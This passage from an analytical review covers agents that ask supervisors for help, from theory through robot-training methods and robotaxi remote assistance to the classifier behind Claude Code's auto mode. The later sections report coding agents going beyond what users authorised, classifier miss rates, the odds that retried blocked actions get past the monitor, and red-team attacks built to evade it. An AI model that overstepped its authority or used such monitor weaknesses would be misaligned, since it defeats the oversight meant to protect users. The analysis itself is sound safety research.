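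The proof builds on the result about catastrophes. The agent never sees a payoff, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the same run satisfies the guarantee for every definition that meets the similarity assumption. The proof uses a definition that captures the risk of ending up in worse states than the supervisor would. Ending up in a worse state can reduce reward by at most one unit on each remaining step, so the total loss of reward is at most about $T$ times the shortfall in safety.

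The sequel uses different settings that lead to fewer queries but a slightly weaker safety guarantee. Over a million steps in one dimension, the agent makes about 32,000 queries, with a safety shortfall of 0.03 and a loss of at most 32,000 units of reward out of a possible million. In ten dimensions, it makes about 530,000 queries and may lose 530,000 units. The researchers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that these rates are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They suggest giving the agent labelled examples at the start so that it does not have to cover the whole space with queries.

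This agent earns reward but learns only by copying the supervisor's policy. Reward therefore cannot draw it towards gaps in its knowledge, as it did in Road Runner. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the supervisor. It does not cover an ordinary reinforcement learner that tries to outperform the supervisor.

### Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent judges what it knows without measuring distances. It starts with a set of hypotheses about the environment, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes more. Unlike the agents above, it can use reward to surpass the supervisor.

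*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, where each hypothesis describes both the environment and the supervisor. It also assumes that the supervisor takes only actions that do no lasting damage, and in every state has at least a small chance of taking the best one. Any action the supervisor might take is therefore safe. The agent takes an action without querying only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the supervisor has some chance of taking that action.

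Ignoring constants, over a planning horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's agent queries at most about 32 times and loses at most about 32,000 units of reward. But both limits grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, they are 1,000 times larger, and the limit on the loss exceeds all the reward available. For that many hypotheses, the limit falls below the total reward only when the horizon is longer than about a trillion steps.

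*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses until they make up a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. It asks for help when the supervisor seems likely to earn noticeably more, or when every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

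The safety proof considers an event that has never happened, such as an explosion. Among the hypotheses is one that matches the real environment exactly until the explosion and then gives zero reward for ever. No observation made before an explosion can count against this hypothesis any more than against the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes it into account, so causing an explosion has a worst case of zero and the agent either does something else or asks. If $w_E$ is the initial probability of the hypothesis, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

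$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Nobody has to describe the explosion in advance or recognise the actions that lead to it. However, an initial probability of one in 100,000 would require a $\beta$ of 0.9999999 to keep the chance below 1%. The agent's performance eventually matches the supervisor's, and its rate of queries approaches zero, but the proof does not establish how soon. Nobody could run the agent with so many hypotheses, because updating them all is intractable. The guarantee also assumes that the true environment is one of these hypotheses.

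*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design and gives a rate. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a large loss, a reward of $-L$, is possible. After a long period of high rewards, it expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. It hands control to a supervisor whenever its expected total reward falls below a fixed level. It also hands over control at random times, for a number of steps in a row, to learn from the supervisors. The agent's reward falls short of the best supervisor's by more than a small margin on only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. A simple event can happen for the first time only while a supervisor is in control.

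The supervisor's share of the work approaches zero, but slowly. The proof uses a schedule in which the agent starts a random handover with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and the handover lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, at the millionth step the agent waits about 100 steps between handovers, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. The supervisor is therefore in control about 70% of the time at that point, and about 26% after a billion steps. A schedule with fewer handovers might work well, but the theorem would not cover it.

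### The cost of never being wrong

The "knows what it knows" framework has a stricter aim than any of these agents because it allows no wrong answers. The learner asks for help whenever the rules it has not ruled out give different answers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) shows how much the number of questions depends on what the learner knows about the possible rules.

In one of their examples, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One customer always starts a fight unless one particular other customer is there to prevent it. Twenty customers can form over a million different groups, and an owner who memorised the result for each group might need to see them all. An owner who knows that there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker has only 380 pairs to consider, so needs to ask fewer than 380 times.

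Rare dangers are the worst case for this approach. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a rule under which exactly one of $2^n$ possible inputs is positive. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "negative" every time and be wrong only once, while one that must be certain may have to see $2^n-1$ examples first, which is over a million when $n$ is 20. If the positive input is a catastrophic action, the single mistake is the catastrophe, so the learner that always answers "negative" is useless. Plaut and colleagues avoid needing so many examples by allowing mistakes and assuming that mistakes near a labelled example do little harm. A single dangerous input surrounded by safe ones violates that assumption unless $L$ is very large.

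### The supervisor, the deadline and the policy class

Plaut and colleagues measure an agent's safety relative to its supervisor's. If a supervisor's policy would cause one catastrophe in a million steps on average, the supervisor has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with a shortfall of 0.01 may have only a 36% chance. They suggest avoiding high-stakes applications unless the supervisor is almost always safe. People who watch for rare events do not meet that standard, but these agents need something easier from a supervisor. As Ebtekar and Cohen point out, their supervisor only has to know one safe action, whereas the supervisor in the Atari experiments had to recognise every catastrophic one.

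The proofs of Plaut and colleagues also assume that the supervisor's policy is fixed, with one answer for each situation. But robot operators who watched the same failure twice often chose different moments to step in. If a supervisor's answers varied like this, the algorithm would sometimes lower the weight of the policy it should follow.

All of these models assume that the environment waits for the supervisor's answer, but some environments, such as traffic, do not. Where waiting is impossible, the designer could give the agent a safe default, such as doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no supervisor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which is always safe but teaches it nothing. The paper proves that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss approaches zero,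 because the policy may be useful or disastrous there and the agent can only find out by trying it. The paper's algorithm therefore follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situations. The limit on its losses again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

The distance check must also be exact. In the sequel, Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. If a detector places an unfamiliar situation close to a labelled one, the limit on how bad a mistake can be no longer applies.

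Finally, the designer has to specify a class of policies that includes the supervisor's. A narrow class probably leaves out how a person really behaves, but broadening it weakens the guarantee, because the limit on mistakes is proportional to the class's VC dimension. If the dimension were 20,000, about the number of adjustable weights in the Road Runner blocker, the limit, which is 100 mistakes for a dimension of 1, would rise to two million, twice the number of steps in the run.

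Even a simple policy class can be too large to search. The 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on its list, which is proven to hold at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For a million steps in one dimension, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, so the limit for a class with VC dimension 2 is about 170 billion policies.

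## Rules for requesting feedback, tested in practice

A system with a novelty detector still needs a rule for when the detector's score justifies interrupting someone. In principle, the system should ask whenever the expected harm of acting alone exceeds the burden of asking. Engineers rarely know either quantity, so most systems use a substitute, such as a fixed limit on the number of requests. Researchers have mostly tested whether these requests help an agent finish its task, not whether they prevent harm.

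### When a query is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is catastrophic, $H$ the harm it would do, $c$ the cost of a query and $m$ the chance that the supervisor approves a catastrophic action by mistake. Acting alone has an expected cost of $pH$. Asking costs $c$, plus the harm that the supervisor fails to prevent, $mpH$. The system should therefore ask when

$$pH > c + mpH, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{(1-m)H}.$$

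Suppose a collision by a warehouse robot costs \$5,000. A query takes 30 seconds of a supervisor's time at \$30 an hour, which costs 25 cents. The supervisor misses 10% of catastrophic actions. The robot should then ask whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.25/(0.9 × 5,000), or about 1 in 18,000.

Such a low threshold is difficult to apply. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 54,000 similar actions without a collision to show that the probability is below it. If the harm were a death, valued at \$10 million, the threshold would be 1 in 36 million, far below any probability a classifier's score can measure. For harms this serious, the system should ask unless there is another good reason to think the action is safe.

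If the supervisor would almost certainly answer wrongly or too late, $m$ is close to 1, and under the rule no probability of harm justifies the query. The system then needs another way to avoid the danger, such as stopping.

### Why neither novelty nor estimated risk is enough

A system that asks for feedback on everything novel doesn't account for how much harm is possible. Suppose the warehouse opens an empty new wing, and the robot takes 10,000 steps there before the detector stops classifying it as novel. The worst the robot can do is scrape a wall, which costs \$20 and happens once in 1,000 steps. Asking at every step would cost \$2,500 to prevent \$200 of damage.

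A rule that requests help in unfamiliar situations can also miss familiar ones where help is needed. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves an eating utensil close to a person's mouth, which requires precision even if the robot has done it thousands of times. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in simulated driving between a policy's uncertainty and the moments when a person would step in, such as when the car in front suddenly turns right.

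Estimated risk has the opposite weakness. Because it comes from past labels, it can be too low for hazards those labels don't cover. If the robot's log contains no glass doors, the classifier may put the chance of hitting one at one in a million, and the cost rule would then let the robot drive on.

A better system uses the estimated probability of catastrophe where labels support it and assumes a high probability elsewhere. To avoid needless questions in the empty wing, the designer also has to specify that little harm is possible there, because neither score provides that information.

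### ThriftyDAgger and its budget

ThriftyDAgger combines the two scores. It trains a robot by imitation, and the robot hands control to a person when it needs help. Among earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger requested help when they predicted that the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's, while EnsembleDAgger used novelty.

1. Disagreement among an ensemble of policies, all trained on the supervisor's demonstrations, measures novelty.
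2. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete its task from the present state, giving less weight to later success. Risk is one minus this estimate.
3. The supervisor chooses a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps. The system sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed it.
4. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. The risk score therefore matters only in familiar states, where the network has had data to learn from.
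5. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below its median. This stricter condition prevents rapid switching back and forth.
6. After each episode, the policy learns from the person's actions and the risk network from everyone's.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A person controlled the arm by keyboard when it asked for help. The next table gives the averages per successful training episode and how often the trained arm succeeded without help.

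| Method | What triggers an intervention | Interventions | Steps under human control | Unassisted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement, with longer interventions | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | A person who watches throughout | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

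ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but had them in control for the most steps. If each interruption takes as much of the person's time as $L$ steps, the total burden per episode is the number of interventions times $L$, plus the steps under human control. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger has a lower burden than SafeDAgger when $L$ is above about 8, and a lower burden than LazyDAgger only when $L$ is above about 52. ThriftyDAgger also had roughly three times as many human actions to learn from as LazyDAgger, so part of its higher success rate may come from more data rather than better-timed requests.

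Removing either score reduced the unassisted successes from 73 to 49. In a further test of the trained arms, with a person available to help, the full version succeeded in all 20 trials, the novelty-only version in 18, and the risk-only version in 12. The risk-only version asked for help about once every three successful trials, compared with 1.35 times per trial for the full version, so it probably failed to ask when it needed to. The novelty-only version asked about as often as the full one. This does not show that a novelty rule keeps requests low, because its threshold had been fixed in advance by the budget.

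The budget makes the supervisor's workload predictable, although two thresholds of 1% can together produce requests on nearly 2% of steps, as they did in this test. A more serious weakness is that the budget can leave dangerous states uncovered. If 3% of familiar states were dangerous, a risk threshold that only 1% of states exceed would cover at most a third of them. The budget limits requests to what the supervisor has time for, even in a more dangerous environment, where the cost rule would produce more requests.

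Saunders and colleagues (2017) set the condition that the human may stop supervising in familiar regions only if no new kind of catastrophe can be missed. A system that meets this condition cannot also guarantee that it will stay within a budget for feedback requests, because the number of requests depends on how many novel situations the agent encounters.

### What has replaced ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger's networks have to be trained separately for each task. Newer systems reduce this work by using models trained on many tasks. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general model that estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 from the robot's camera images and a description of the task. The robot hands over control if the estimate falls steadily by at least 0.05 over 75 steps, or shows no upward trend over 225 steps. The rule is the same for every task and does not change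 as the policy learns.

On four simulated tasks, the rule had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, which is the average of the share of failed runs in which it raised an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it did not. On four real tasks, such as stacking blocks, robots trained with Reward-DAgger succeeded without help in 51 of 80 final trials, compared with 42 for ThriftyDAgger and 44 for another method, Diff-DAgger. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers also report that the two older methods often asked for help during runs that were going well.

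However, Reward-DAgger detects a failure only after it begins. In simulation, at settings with a balanced accuracy of 0.95, the alarm in failed runs came on average 30% to 45% of the way through the allotted time. That is early enough to help a robot that keeps missing its grip, but too late if it has already dropped a cup. Li and colleagues say this limits the method in high-risk settings and suggest adding a model that predicts failures. ThriftyDAgger's risk score is meant to predict them, so Reward-DAgger is a better substitute for ThriftyDAgger in training robots than as a safeguard.

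### Finishing a task and avoiding harm

An agent that asks for help to finish its task can skip a question and try again if it fails. An agent that asks in order to avoid harm may cause a catastrophe by skipping a single question, though asking many needless ones may do little harm. ThriftyDAgger's risk score is suited to finishing the task because, like UniIntervene's progress estimate, it concerns the task and not the harm done along the way.

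In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) also studied requests that keep a task moving. They trained a policy in simulated tunnel exploration to ask for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve matters. A request earned a reward if the person's help led the robot to new ground, and a penalty if the help achieved nothing. The policy therefore takes into account whether the person can help, which novelty and risk scores leave out.

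Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, for three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check the labels of objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy raised the alerts in the remaining session.

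| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight useful alerts per session under the fixed rule and seven under the learned policy. Useless alerts fell from about nine to four, so the improvement came mostly from leaving out requests that achieved nothing. This is a clear gain for exploration, but a study of safety would also have to count the times the robot should have asked and did not, which these measures do not include. Participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions.

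### A language model as the adviser

The adviser can also be a language model. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, tested a system called ASK, which consults a language model when a trained policy is uncertain. ASK estimates the uncertainty by running the policy 100 times with dropout, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the language model chooses the next move. The agent had to cross a frozen lake, a small grid with holes in it, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

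On new maps of the size the policy had trained on, querying a language model brought no real gain. The policy alone averaged 0.79 on the largest maps, and no version of ASK did better. With the smallest language model, ASK queried the model on 59% of steps on those maps but changed almost none of the policy's moves, so nearly all the queries were wasted. With a medium-sized model, ASK changed more moves and the average fell to 0.71, so an adviser that is worse than the agent can lower performance as well as waste time.

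The results were very different when the policy was trained on the largest grid and tested on smaller ones. On the smallest, it scored zero by itself and 0.95 with either of the two largest language models. But ASK consulted the language model on every step, so its threshold played no part in choosing when to ask. The result shows that good advice can make a failing policy succeed on an unfamiliar grid, but not that ASK can identify when advice is needed. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the combination is necessary because language models alone scored near zero on test maps. Those maps were the larger ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy contributed on the small ones.

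The reward also does not distinguish unsafe failures from harmless ones. An agent scores zero whether it falls into a hole or wanders safely until time runs out.

### Language-model agents that do not ask

When the agent is a language model, the user often has the information it is missing. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed, made vague or contradicted. For example, a task might call for "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the altered information.

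Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions on the database tasks but not inspect the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%.

The researchers tested four leading models of early 2026, giving each three attempts per task. With all the information, the models completed 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best completed just under 40%. On the programming tasks, the best result was about 10%. Two OpenAI models rarely asked. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer without asking. Newer models have since appeared, so these scores may no longer describe the best systems.

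However, the researchers were able to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it completed more of the held-out tasks as well. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

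These rewards imply their own version of the cost rule. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 at the end, or 0.55. A question is worth asking if its chance of finding a gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That threshold seems reasonable for questions to a colleague who dislikes interruptions, but the warehouse robot should ask even when the chance is as low as 1 in 18,000. A model trained with HiL-Bench's rewards could learn to stay silent about unlikely but severe dangers.

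The benchmark's main score has the same limitation. It is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps that the agent asks about. A safety system that asks about every catastrophic action would score about 2% if 99 of every 100 questions were needless. Yet at 25 cents a question, it would cost only \$25 to flag each \$5,000 collision to the supervisor.

### Blocking first and judging later

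If the environment can wait, blocking suspicious actions immediately and judging them together later saves time, because the interruption takes up most of each query. Suppose 29 of the 30 seconds per query in the warehouse example go to stopping other work and returning to it. Answering 40 queries a day one at a time takes 20 minutes. Judging all 40 in one sitting, at 0.8 seconds each, takes about a minute, including the single interruption.

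Later review has drawbacks too. The agent cannot use a harmless action until the person approves it, so it may stand idle or learn more slowly. The person also has to judge from a recording that ends before the blocked action takes effect, and so cannot see what it would have done. The prevalence effect remains, although the person has time to look again.

### Handing control to someone who was not watching

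Many systems do need an immediate answer. The person they call may be doing something else and must first work out what is happening.

Hoque and colleagues tested such handovers with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots and played a card memory game when no robot needed help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in 350 steps, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. When participants instead watched all three robots continuously, without the game, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, fewer than when participants responded to ThriftyDAgger's requests.

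In this test, a robot that asked for help stood still until its turn came. Jiang and colleagues found that, after an alert, their robot took an average of 14 seconds to resume exploring effectively under the fixed rule and 11 under the learned policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. A stuck robot can wait that long, but a car at 45 mph travels more than 200 metres in 11 seconds.

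When the environment does not pause for an answer, the system therefore has to make itself safe before one arrives. It can also ask earlier, but earlier warnings are usually less certain and cause more false alarms.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore them or approve requests without looking. The cost rule above treats the supervisor's miss rate $m$ as fixed. If $m$ rises with the number of requests, asking more often can make the system less safe.

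Suppose a system with a strict threshold sends 20 requests a day, which cover 95% of catastrophic actions. The supervisor recognises 90% of those, so together they stop about 86%. With a looser threshold, the system sends 200 requests a day, which cover 99% of catastrophic actions, but the tired supervisor recognises only 80% of those, so together they stop about 79%. A rule for requesting feedback should therefore account for how much each request reduces the supervisor's attention to the others.

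These figures are invented, and the robot studies provide little evidence about the real ones. Jiang and colleagues mention alert fatigue but did not measure it, and ten-minute sessions with 17 alerts were unlikely to reveal it. Hoque and colleagues found that people reported more frustration with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them 22 times in 350 steps, than with ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted them about eight times. Frustration may make people careless, but the study did not test this.

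### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already use requests for help on public roads. Waymo's own account, *Advice, not control* (2026), says that its cars request help and that remote agents do not continuously monitor the cars. The agents give advice, which the driving system can accept or reject. As of February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team for crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car.

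In its account, Waymo does not report how often its cars request help, but its staffing figures imply an upper limit. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides, so each ride gets at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average. If each request took a minute, the cars could average at most about 1.8 requests per ride, and the true number could be far lower.

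Other companies have been no more open. Senator Ed Markey asked seven operators how many requests their vehicles make per mile or trip. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, a shuttle operator, withheld its figures, saying they were not comparable and could mislead. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much the vehicles rely on people.

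Remote agents give advice instead of vetoes because of the delay in their responses. Waymo reports a typical delay of 150 milliseconds each way to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 45 mph, a car travels 6 to 10 metres during the signal's round trip, and another 30 metres if the agent takes 1.5 seconds to react. An agent can usefully say that a road is closed, because it will still be closed a few seconds later, but cannot respond in time to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

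The vehicle therefore has to be safe even if nobody answers its request. Aurora says its truck then carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts and have to leave their workstations during breaks. Such shifts would be far too long for continuous watching. Whether they suit people who answer occasional requests depends partly on how often the requests come, which Aurora does not publish.

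In these arrangements, the person usually proposes an action and the machine can refuse it, the reverse of Saunders and colleagues' experiments. However, May Mobility's agents may also approve manoeuvres that the vehicle suggests outside its pre-approved behaviour. Remote assistance mainly helps a vehicle finish its journey, and protects people only as far as the driving system itself detects danger.

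All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. His office says a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a vehicle can follow bad advice, asking for help carries its own risk, which should be counted when deciding whether to ask.

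## Classifiers that replace approval of each action

The largest current use of a classifier in place of human approval is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on its user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started by default in auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead. The agent is in use rather than in training, so, unlike in Road Runner, reward does not push it towards the classifier's mistakes. The classifier is also a language model that follows written instructions, rather than a model fitted to a single supervisor's vetoes.

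### What the classifier judges

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take.

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead unchecked, as do commands that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python script.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked. The user can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.
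3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. Allowed actions take effect. If the output is "block", the classifier processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs rarely.

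The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off security logs. They also explain how to tell what the user has authorised. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent looks through the jobs on a shared computer cluster and tries to cancel the one with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, because the job may belong to somebody else.

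Saunders and colleagues called an action catastrophic only if it was unacceptable under any circumstances. Most of the actions on Anthropic's list are acceptable if the user asked for them, so the classifier has to judge consent as well as danger. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination comes closer to the older definition, because the classifier should never approve it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

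The classifier judges consent from the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse on dangerous actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the commands, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Because the classifier does not receive results, it cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

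### When control returns to the user

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. This resembles action pruning in Road Runner, where the agent had to choose again, but auto mode adds no penalty. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the session ends.

Repeated blocking triggers this return, but an unfamiliar action does not. If the classifier wrongly passes one, it takes effect without a request to the user. The rule is meant for an agent that keeps attempting something the classifier rejects, but each attempt is another chance for a miss. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% in March 2026. At that rate, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous action would get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%, if the classifier's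 mistakes were independent. Similar versions would probably get similar verdicts, which would bring the chance closer to 17%.

### The figures from March 2026

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Classifier | Harmless actions stopped | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
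|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also releases about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With the first stage alone, false blocks would bring a session to the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and auto mode would keep interrupting the user. With both stages, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

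The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. The classifier missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, or 17%. If those 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would be about 9% to 30%. But they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those. Even if both rates are accurate, most blocks will be false when dangerous actions are rare, as the earlier example with these rates showed.

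In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

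The classifier's miss rate of 17% is an improvement on human approval only if people miss more. Anthropic acknowledged in March that a user who approved every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused an agent's commands in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. They refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

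Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the tester to the classifier gains 0.6 percentage points but requires someone to answer every request, while adding the classifier to the tester gains 76 points.

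The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which also suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. So when the classifier fails, a person is a weaker safeguard than the testers' average refusal rate of 13.6% implies.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fall resembles the vigilance decrement. But even early in a session, testers missed five commands in six, so fatigue explains only a small part of their misses. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start.

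### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain a change in the product, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and they may not have known the code well enough to notice that a command was out of place. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully, but even one three times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command would catch only 41%, less than half of what the classifier caught.

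A more serious limitation is the kind of danger tested. The researchers planted clearly dangerous commands, so the testers and the classifier mainly had to recognise danger. Most of the March misses came from judging consent, where users should have an advantage because they know what they meant. The experiment provides little evidence about commands that are dangerous only because the user wanted something slightly different.

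Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If there were only twenty, each shown to about fifty people, the 89% would measure the classifier's performance on only twenty dangers, and failing on a few of them could account for all 116 misses. The comparison also does not include harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, although the false-block rate from March makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the result.

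### Approval in everyday use

In Anthropic's records of real use, users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that the company reported in March. This rate alone does not show that users are careless, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.99% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they seem to read some requests closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and reading plans closely does not mean that they read permission requests closely.

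Users' settings changes are better evidence that people stop approving each command. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, the alternative to auto mode is no supervision, so even a classifier with a substantial miss rate is an improvement.

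Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for that mode would be lower even if the classifier prevented no harm.

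Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless commands has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the figure could arise without any dangerous commands. Anthropic's own incidents are more persuasive. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, it tried to stop processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress. The classifier blocked both, but these examples don't show how often it misses dangerous actions.

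### Attacks made for the test

Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and in response Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

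One advantage of a prompted classifier over the Atari blockers is that its developer can respond to a newly found weakness by changing the classifier's instructions or the information it receives, without collecting thousands of new vetoes. The improvement on unseen attacks is evidence that the change did more than patch the examples Apollo had shared. But Apollo produced these attacks deliberately, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

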